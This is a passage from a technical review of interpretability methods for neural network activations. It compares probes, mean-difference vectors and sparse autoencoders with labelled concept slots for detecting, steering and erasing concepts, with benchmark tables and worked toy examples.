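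SwordBench moved the question to image models, where there is one activation for the whole image and no need to choose a token. Zaigrajew and colleagues estimate a vector $v$ of length 1 for each concept and remove the concept by projection:

$$\bar h = h - (v \cdot h)\, v .$$

The first three columns of numbers below are for facial attributes and DINOv2. "Similarity" is the cosine similarity between an attribute's vector and the most similar vector for another attribute. "Accuracy lost" is the drop, in percentage points, in how accurately a classifier tells men from women on faces without the removed attribute. The last column is for a different model, SigLIP, and photos with a watermark that misleads a classifier. It shows how much of the lost accuracy was not recovered by removing the watermark's vector, for two pairs of classes.

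| Source of the vector | AUROC | Similarity | Accuracy lost | Watermark damage left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 39%, 69% |
| Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 49%, 66% |
| Difference in means | 0.83 | 0.82 | 15.3 | 11%, 19% |
| SAE, logistic regression on all latents | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 34%, 73% |
| SAE, 16 selected latents | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 65%, 66% |
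| SAE, difference in means | 0.83 | 0.84 | 16.2 | 24%, 56% |
| SAE, latents weighted by their own AUROC | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 24%, 66% |

A support vector machine is another kind of linear probe. Probes look nearly perfect in the "accuracy lost" column and poor in the last one, while the difference in means shows the opposite pattern. The two-concept example shows how this can happen. When the first concept is absent and $c_2 = 1$, the activation is $(0.6,\ 0.8)$. Its dot product with the read direction is zero, so projecting that direction out changes nothing. Projecting out the write direction leaves $(0,\ 0.8)$, which lowers $c_1$ from 0 to −0.6.

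If the first concept is present, with $c_1 = 2$, projecting out the write direction also turns $(2.6,\ 0.8)$ into $(0,\ 0.8)$, so the result is the same with or without the concept. Projecting out the read direction is the same as the earlier edit that subtracted $1.28\,r_1$ and raised $c_2$ from 1 to 2.2. Projecting out a read direction therefore does harm only on inputs with the concept, but "accuracy lost" covers only inputs without it.

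Correlations between attributes probably add to the mean difference's losses on faces. Bald people in photographs are mostly men, so the mean difference for baldness presumably includes part of the gender direction, which the classifier needs.

A method can also score well on "accuracy lost" without doing anything useful. The SAE method in the last row has the best value, 0.01, but its vectors for different attributes are almost identical, so it can't be removing one attribute at a time. Overall, the SAE methods are not clearly better or worse than the direct ones. The SAE methods all use plain SAEs, and nobody has yet run SwordBench with concept slots.

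A method that isn't in the table left the least watermark damage, at 4% and 15%. It uses the main direction of the differences between paired activations. Each pair came from the same photo with and without the watermark, so little else differed, which is also the idea behind the Sparse Shift Autoencoder. The vector was a poor detector, with F1 scores of 0.51 and 0.54. With image noise and blur instead of a watermark, even the best methods left 93% and 81% of the damage.

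### Directions that work together

Using hundreds of concepts at once requires directions that don't interfere with each other. *ConceptBasis* (Zhou and Gerych, 2026) separates two reasons why estimated directions overlap. Concepts can occur together in the data, which makes their mean differences point in more similar directions. The model can also represent the concepts with overlapping directions, and better statistical estimation won't remove that overlap.

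Their method doesn't use an autoencoder. It trains small networks, called adapters, on top of the image and text embeddings of SigLIP 2, a frozen model that matches pictures with captions. A language model first labels about 18,000 images for each of 256 concepts. Let $Y$ contain these labels and $Z$ the adapted embeddings, both with their averages subtracted. A regression on all the labels together then gives one direction per concept:

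$$B = \left(\frac{Y^\top Y}{n} + \alpha I\right)^{-1} \frac{Y^\top Z}{n} .$$

Row $k$ of $B$ estimates how the embedding changes with concept $k$ when the other 255 labels stay the same, so it is a write direction. The small constant $\alpha$ keeps the estimates stable when concepts are rare or strongly correlated. A penalty on the squared cosine similarities between rows then trains the adapters to move the directions apart, and a contrastive loss keeps each image's embedding close to its caption's.

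Zhou and Gerych also read concepts by taking dot products with these directions. To test combinations, they add up the scores for ten attributes of an image and check whether that image ranks in the top five of 278 images from classes that weren't in the training data. Random guessing would succeed 1.8% of the time.

| Training of the adapters | Directions | Overlap | Ten-attribute retrieval | Reading AUROC |
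|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching images and captions only | group means | 0.171 | 0.572 | 0.907 |
| The same, plus separating group means | group means | 0.124 | 0.620 | not reported |
| The same, plus separating regression directions (ConceptBasis) | regression | 0.057 | 0.728 | 0.868 |
| The same, plus ten-attribute-style retrieval | regression | 0.104 | 0.822 | 0.900 |

"Overlap" is the root mean square of the cosine similarities between different concepts. Random directions in 256 dimensions would have an overlap of about 0.063, so ConceptBasis reduces overlap to roughly chance level.

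Group means are better at reading single concepts because, like the probe in the earlier example, they can use correlated concepts as evidence. The regression directions are somewhat less accurate at this but combine better. Matching whole captions with images worked equally well in all four cases, at about 0.97.

Training directly on retrieval with combined attributes (last row) gave much better retrieval than ConceptBasis, and almost the same reading accuracy as group means, with nearly twice the overlap. So low overlap helps with combining concepts but isn't necessary for it. Making the directions of the first adapter exactly orthogonal after training raised retrieval only to 0.657, because the embeddings still overlapped. Zhou and Gerych suggest that separate directions should allow edits with fewer side effects, but they didn't test any edits.

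SpLiCE, an earlier method that writes an image embedding as a sparse sum of directions for English words, had a reading accuracy of only 0.536 AUROC. On images where a concept was present, the direction with exactly that name had a weight of zero 92.7% of the time. For a tiger, SpLiCE used "tiger" and "wildlife" but not "animal". This looks like feature absorption again, although SpLiCE isn't an SAE. It shows that naming every direction in advance doesn't help if sparsity alone determines which ones are used.

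### Finding concepts that nobody has named

Peng and colleagues argue that these disappointing results all come from tasks in which someone specifies the concept in advance, namely detection, steering and the removal of dangerous knowledge. SAEs have done well when the concept was unknown and had to be found, as when researchers ask what makes people click on a headline. Probes can't be used for this, because researchers would have to guess the concepts before training the probes.

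In one of the two main examples, from earlier work, Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on embeddings of headlines and selected the latents that best predicted how many people clicked. A language model then described each selected latent, which gave hypotheses such as "headlines about protests get more clicks". These hypotheses were statistically significant more often than those from topic models, word counts or direct questions to a language model, and human raters found them more helpful. In the other, Lindsey and colleagues studied how language models produce their answers. After a model wrote a line of verse ending in "grab it", a latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the next line, which ended with that word.

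Mistakes in the latents matter less for this kind of work because once a latent has suggested a concept, people can label the texts for that concept and test the hypothesis without the SAE. A latent that misses a third of the relevant headlines can still lead to a true discovery, whereas a toxicity monitor that missed a third of toxic texts would be of little use.

The distinction is useful, but it doesn't explain all the evidence. Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAEs to look for spurious correlations and faulty labels in datasets, which are unknown in Peng and colleagues' sense. The SAEs found such problems, but simple methods without SAEs could find them too. Simple methods could also find the difference in answer length that temporal SAE latents revealed in a preference dataset. Peng and colleagues don't rule out that better SAEs will become competitive on known concepts, and they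 acknowledge that some researchers consider those tasks more important.

It is also unclear how much an SAE leaves undiscovered. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on synthetic data with known features, in which three of four modern designs recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. Choi and colleagues' synthetic tests gave much better recovery with fewer concepts, so these numbers depend heavily on the setup. A search that finds a small share of the concepts can still produce good hypotheses, but the lack of a latent for a concept is very weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

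### What labels cost in reconstruction and discovery

Zhang and McCoy (2026) directly compare plain and supervised SAEs in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*. They used sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs, so they knew in advance which concepts to expect. Each concept is a word in a particular position, such as "actor" as the subject. One SAE used TopK without labels, and the other had an additional loss that tied its latents to these concepts. "Quality" is the chance that a concept's latent is more active on a sentence with the concept than on one without it (an AUROC).

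| Model | Variance explained, TopK | Variance explained, supervised | Quality, TopK | Quality, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 0.980 | 0.968 | 72.5% | 100.0% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.989 | 0.987 | 92.6% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.979 | 0.965 | 80.8% | 99.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.971 | 0.998 | 94.1% | 99.8% |
| OLMo2-13B | 0.984 | 0.989 | 94.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.990 | 0.991 | 97.9% | 99.5% |

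Training with labels barely affected reconstruction, which was slightly worse on the three embedding models and slightly better on the three language models. The supervised SAEs had better latents on all six models, as expected, since they were trained on the same concepts that the test measures. The more interesting result is that the TopK SAEs came close on the language models without labels.

Zhang and McCoy also built SAEs directly from a formula that represents a sentence as a sum of words bound to positions. These SAEs explained 96% of the variance on average, and their quality was between 95% and 100%, so training an SAE is hardly necessary in this setting.

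These sentences suit supervision unusually well because the list of concepts is complete. In ordinary text, the labelled concepts cover a tiny part of what an activation contains, and the free latents have to represent the rest. The trade-off can then be worse, as it was for G-SAE on personal information.

The template sentences also leave nothing to discover. A slot can only represent its assigned concept, so any discoveries have to come from the free latents. No study has compared these with a plain SAE's latents on a task like the one with headlines. Constraints that don't use concept labels, such as contrastive penalties and paired differences, are more promising for discovery, but they haven't been compared with plain SAEs on such a task either.

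In the table below, a dagger (†) marks cells without a direct test. Those entries follow from how the methods work.

| | Probe or mean difference | Plain autoencoder | Constrained latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels needed | yes; 144 examples per concept in AxBench | none for training, but some to choose a good latent for a known concept | labels for every slot, or suitable pairs of inputs |
| Detecting a known concept | best or close to best | usually somewhat worse | better than a plain autoencoder, mixed against probes |
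| Detection under changed conditions | better than plain SAEs | often worse than probes | should suffer less from changed correlations † |
| Side effects of changing a concept | low or high, depending on the vector and the measure | mixed; better with a nested design | should be low if the decoder column is a good write direction † |
| Reconstruction | none | good | from equally good to clearly worse |
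| Finding unnamed concepts | not possible without guessing them first | useful if people check the results | possible with free latents † |

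## Does an aligned latent show the model's own structure or one imposed by training?

A slot's alignment with a concept can come from its training labels alone. Like a probe, a slot trained on labels can represent any property that a linear classifier can read from the activations. If separate slots for birth city and employer work, a slot trained on the made-up concept "the question asks for a birth city or an employer" should work too, because its encoder row can be roughly the sum of the other two slots' rows. That slot's success would not show that the model has a unit for the combination. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that AlignSAE's one-to-one slots come from supervised training.

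The paper's biographies also contain a less artificial case. Each company in the dataset has a headquarters city, and the paper's count of possible people has no separate factor for work city, so the employer apparently determines it. GPT-2 could work out where someone works by retrieving the city directly or by retrieving the employer and then its headquarters. Training would produce a "work city" slot whichever method GPT-2 used.

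### Random labels

Control tasks can show how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, randomly assigned each word a part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. If "walk" is always labelled an adverb, for example, a probe can learn this only by memorising the word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy. The second layer of ELMo, an early language model, gave about the same accuracy as a random representation but much higher selectivity.

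However, low selectivity is hard to interpret. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table can solve these control tasks without any training, by returning the tag a word had in the training data, or the most common tag if the word is new. If 5% of the test words are new and the most common tag is wrong for 80% of them, the table's accuracy is $1 - 0.05 \times 0.8 = 0.96$. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task drops substantially when the probe reads a randomly initialised model, so this accuracy also depends on how well the activations preserve word identity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property, but a model can encode a property without using it.

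A control task for AlignSAE could assign the 12 training wordings to the six slots at random, so that "Where was X born?" might share a slot with "What company does X work for?" With 768 activation dimensions, a linear encoder can probably separate 12 clusters of activations however they are grouped, so accuracy on the control task should also be nearly perfect. The accuracy of 1.000 on training wordings is therefore very weak evidence about GPT-2's own structure.

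The accuracy of 0.912 on unseen wordings is better evidence, since a random grouping gives a new wording no correct slot. But some unseen wordings are very close to the training ones. For example, training includes "Which college did X attend?" and the test includes "Which university did X attend?" Yang and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write paraphrases, such as a question about "the calendar date that marks Todd Raul Hanson's arrival", but left them out of the main tests because GPT-2 often couldn't answer them. GPT-2's accuracy on the unseen wordings was 0.809, so in at least about a tenth of cases the right slot was the largest but the model still gave the wrong answer.

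### Random networks

Another control is to train the same autoencoder on a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so any concepts the autoencoder finds must come from the text, the labels or the architecture. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with plain SAEs on Pythia models of many sizes. In many settings, the scores for reconstruction and for automatic descriptions of latents were similar to those from trained models.

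One explanation is that text is already sparse. Most words are absent from any given passage, and even a random network gives different words different vectors, so an SAE can find latents for single words. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared the latents themselves and found only a little similarity between SAEs from random and trained networks, so similar scores don't mean that the latents are the same. SAEs from the same trained model, Pythia-70M, were more alike.

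Concept slots could easily fail the random-weights control. Even with random weights, attention carries some information about earlier words to the last token, so a slot trained on a random GPT-2's activations might well detect the word "born". AlignSAE's poor accuracy at layer 0 doesn't replace this control, because by layer 6 even a random network's last token would contain some of this information.

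No one seems to have published results with random labels or random networks for AlignSAE, G-SAE or the Sparse Shift Autoencoder. Yang and colleagues tested AlignSAE on unseen wordings and swaps, Härle and colleagues tested G-SAE on steering, and Joshi and colleagues tested the Sparse Shift Autoencoder on steering and transfer to new kinds of words.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* randomises parts of the SAE instead of the network. In one version, the decoder columns stay at their random starting values. In another, they can move, but their cosine similarity to the starting values has to stay at 0.8 or above. A third version freezes the encoder weights. These are results for Gemma 2 2B, with the first row from a JumpReLU SAE and the others from BatchTopK:

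| Measure | Fully trained | Decoder near random | Decoder random | Encoder random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Probing with one latent | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| RAVEL | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The paper concludes that these tests can't confirm that an SAE has learned meaningful features. This seems right for probing with one latent, since a random decoder does as well as a trained one. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

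The RAVEL result is less damaging than it looks. A column with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can have 36% of its squared length in a learned direction. The fully random decoders did clearly worse, and a method that does nothing already scores about 0.5. For a G-SAE slot, freezing the decoder would leave the label loss unchanged, so only a steering test could reveal the problem.

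### Interventions and dormant pathways

Swaps and steering seem to be stronger evidence against the objection than any detection score. If adding the "university" column makes GPT-2 name the right university, later layers must respond to that direction, though the model may not normally use it.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate the difference with a small network. It turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, and its output depends on two of them:

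$$(h_1,\ h_2,\ h_3) = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad \text{output} = 2h_2 + h_3 .$$

Only $h_3$ affects the output. The value $h_1$ changes with the input but has no effect on the output, and $h_2$ could affect the output but is always zero, so its pathway is dormant.

Take the inputs 1 and 5, with hidden values $(1,\ 0,\ 1)$ and $(5,\ 0,\ 5)$. Activation patching copies part of one activation into another. Copying only the component along $(1,\ 1,\ 0)$ from the second input to the first gives

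$$(1,\ 0,\ 1) + (2,\ 2,\ 0) = (3,\ 2,\ 1),$$

and the output is now $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, exactly as if the input had been 5. It looks as though this direction carries $x$ to the output. But copying all of $h_1$ and $h_2$ gives $(5,\ 0,\ 1)$, and the output stays at 1. The edit along $(1,\ 1,\ 0)$ used the variation in $h_1$ to switch on $h_2$, which the network never does on its own.

Makelov and colleagues suggest removing the part of the direction that has no effect on the output and patching again. In the example, this leaves $h_2$, and patching it does nothing. One can also compare how much natural activations vary along the two parts.

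The same thing can happen in a language model. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) discusses results on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right name. Patching a misleading direction in a feed-forward block reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the whole block raised it by 8%. A small edit can still mislead. A patch along one direction is never longer than the full difference between the two activations, and in the toy example it is only half as long.

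According to *Whose Effect Is It?*, Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such effects can still be meaningful. There is a good case for this, because a concept's true write direction may well have a part that later layers ignore, so finding such a part doesn't prove that the rest is dormant. It also isn't decisive if patching a direction has a larger effect than patching the whole activation at the same site, because this happened with a direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine. The crucial question is whether the part that affects the output also varies on ordinary inputs.

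Training a constrained autoencoder to reconstruct activations gives some protection against dormant pathways. The column of a perfectly decorrelated slot is $\mathrm{Cov}(h, z)/\mathrm{Var}(z)$, which has no component along a direction in which activations never vary. In the toy network, it would be a multiple of $(1,\ 0,\ 1)$. Leakage removes this protection. If a slot and a free latent both hold $x$, their columns could be $(1,\ 1,\ 1)$ and $(0,\ -1,\ 0)$, which together still reconstruct every activation perfectly. Adding the slot's column alone would then switch on the dormant pathway. Methods that train a vector directly on its effect, such as distributed alignment search, reward any direction that produces the desired effect.

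### Concepts that lie on a curve

Some concepts have no single axis to recover. Language models represent the days of the week on a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. Put the seven days at equal distances on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at $(1,\ 0)$. A latent that reads the first coordinate has these values:

| Monday | Tuesday, Sunday | Wednesday, Saturday | Thursday, Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
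| 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |

Tuesday and Sunday are now indistinguishable, and a single latent with a linear encoder and decoder can reconstruct only half of the variance. A binary latent for Monday alone works better, since a threshold of 0.8 separates Monday from the other days.

Steering remains a problem because no fixed vector moves every day to the next. The vector from Monday to Tuesday is $(-0.38,\ 0.78)$. Adding it to Thursday, at $(-0.90,\ 0.43)$, gives $(-1.28,\ 1.22)$, which is well outside the circle and rotated back toward Wednesday.

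A block of two latents can hold both coordinates of the circle that represents the day, and rotating the code within the block then changes the day. The axes within the block are arbitrary, but this does no harm here because a circle has no preferred axes. A decorrelation penalty could still keep information about the day out of the other latents.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied how plain SAEs represent such concepts. By a manifold they mean a curved, low-dimensional shape on which a concept's activations seem to lie. They wrote template texts that varied mainly in one concept, such as day, year, age, temperature or colour, and applied PCA to the activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Similar values had nearby activations, often along a curve. Moving an activation from the average for one value to the average for another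 changed the model's token probabilities smoothly. (For neighbouring days, this is weak evidence of a curved path, because a straight line between them never gets closer to the centre than 0.90 of the radius.)

An SAE can capture a manifold with a small, fixed group of latents that together give the position on it, or it can tile the manifold, with different latents active in different regions. To see which happens, Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on 500 million tokens, with 64, 128 or 256 active latents, and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. On average, the SAEs needed many more latents than a manifold has dimensions, and the latents' regions overlapped. Bhalla and colleagues call this dilution. For calendar years, some latents followed the last digit and so were active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

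They also made artificial data from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and spirals. SAEs captured the manifolds best at an intermediate level of sparsity, and allowing more active latents led to dilution.

SAEs trained with different random seeds may learn different latents because several sets of latents can tile the same curve in activation space equally well, so neither run has to be wrong. In that case, no single latent represents the concept, and steering with one latent can push the activation off the curve.

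Bhalla and colleagues found the groups afterwards by fitting a statistical model of which latents tend to be active together and which exclude each other. The groups included temperature, colour, political bias and one they hadn't looked for, measurement uncertainty in science. Similarity between decoder columns didn't reveal the groups, though that comparison covered only three concepts with three latents each. They call the statistical approach a workaround until there are methods for finding manifolds directly.

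*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) steers along curves instead of straight lines. It uses polynomial kernel PCA, which in effect applies PCA to products of activation entries. The method shifts the resulting code toward the average for the target class, converts it back into an activation, and adds back the part of the original activation that the mapping lost.

This method worked better than linear steering for several behaviours on two small language models. In artificial data with strong curvature, the steered points strayed about a third as far from the data as with linear steering. The evidence that real activation spaces are curved is less convincing. It rests on the ratio of the shortest distance along a learned surface to the straight-line distance between the codes of a variational autoencoder. If the decoder doubled every distance, this ratio would be 2 even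 without curvature, unless the distances were rescaled first.

The same steering vector can have different effects on different inputs even if concepts aren't curved. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains this unevenness with straight directions that overlap.

### Broad and narrow concepts

In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) work out when a latent can separate a concept from everything else. They treat a concept as the set of activations of all inputs that have it. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so for a finite set of inputs, one latent can separate a concept only if the convex hull of the concept's activations (the smallest convex region containing them) doesn't meet the convex hull of all other activations.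 Several latents that all have to be active can separate the concept as long as no other activation lies inside its hull.

On the circle of days, one latent can separate any single day from the rest. Separating Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days takes three latents, because one boundary is needed to cut off Tuesday, another to cut off Thursday, and a third to cut off the weekend.

The same conditions apply when a broad concept contains a narrow one. One latent can separate dogs from other animals if the activations for dogs lie at the edge of those for animals, but one is not enough if the activations for other animals surround them. In that case, no number of jointly active latents can separate "animals other than dogs" from dogs, because the activations for dogs lie inside the convex hull of those for the other animals. These results describe what ReLU latents can represent,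 and trained latents may do worse.

The form of the label loss also affects whether slots for overlapping concepts can be active together. AlignSAE's alignment loss makes slots compete to be the largest, so slots for "Paris" and "city" would compete on every text about Paris. G-SAE has a separate yes-or-no loss for each slot, so both can be active. With paired texts, the diversity condition can still hold, because going from Paris to London changes "Paris" but not "city", and going from London to an apple changes "city" but not "Paris".

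### Labels that always occur together

Suppose that two concepts have the same value $c$ in every training text. Their contribution to the activation is

$$c\,d_1 + c\,d_2 = c\,(d_1 + u) + c\,(d_2 - u)$$

for any vector $u$. The data reveal the sum $d_1 + d_2$ but not how to divide it, and the labels don't help because both slots have the same target. No loss can separate the concepts without texts in which they differ or some further assumption.

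Concepts with nearly identical labels can still be separated, but this takes many more examples. In a linear regression with two concepts whose correlation is $\rho$, the variance of each estimated write direction is proportional to $1/(1-\rho^2)$. Matching the precision obtained with uncorrelated concepts therefore takes about 5 times as many examples at $\rho = 0.9$ and about 50 times as many at $\rho = 0.99$.

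Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, published in October, measured what happens as two factors become harder to separate. Their autoencoder encodes an activation as $z = e(h)$ and gives the decoder the concept label $c$ directly:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - d(e(h),\, c) \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{HSIC}(z,\, c).$$

The label serves as a concept slot, and $z$ serves as the free latents. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures statistical dependence. With suitable settings, it is zero only if $z$ and $c$ are independent, so it also detects nonlinear leakage that a correlation would miss. Steering means decoding the same $z$ with a different label.

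Simai and colleagues prove that perfect reconstruction and independence are enough for $z$ to keep everything except the concept, and that adding one technical condition makes steering exact. The proofs assume that the concept is independent of everything else that determines the activation.

They tested that assumption on artificial data with a four-valued concept and three other factors. A number $\alpha$ controlled how strongly the concept depended on the first factor, from not at all to completely. Because they had generated the data, they could compare each steered activation with the correct one:

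| $\alpha$ | Steering error | Error without steering | Success according to a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.011 | 1.530 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 1.533 | 1.000 |
| 0.75 | 0.118 | 1.537 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.206 | 1.544 | 1.000 |

The steering error grew nearly 19-fold while the classifier's measured success rate stayed perfect. The classifier only tested whether the steered activation looked like the target class, so it missed changes to other factors. Leakage also stayed at chance for every $\alpha$. However, the first factor became harder to recover from $z$, while the other two could still be recovered almost perfectly. A leakage test can therefore give a perfect result even when the autoencoder has removed more than the concept.

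The results on real text are good by comparison with earlier methods. On biographies encoded by BERT, an older language model, classifiers recovered gender from $z$ with about 56% accuracy, close to guessing, and profession with about 74%. The previous best method kept only 56–61% accuracy for profession at the same level of gender leakage. (For every method, these are the best of five random seeds.)

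Toxicity is harder to separate from topic. In Simai and colleagues' data, a text's topic alone predicts toxicity with 71.4% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, so a code that preserves the topic must also contain some information about toxicity. Separating the two would require toxic and harmless texts on the same topics.
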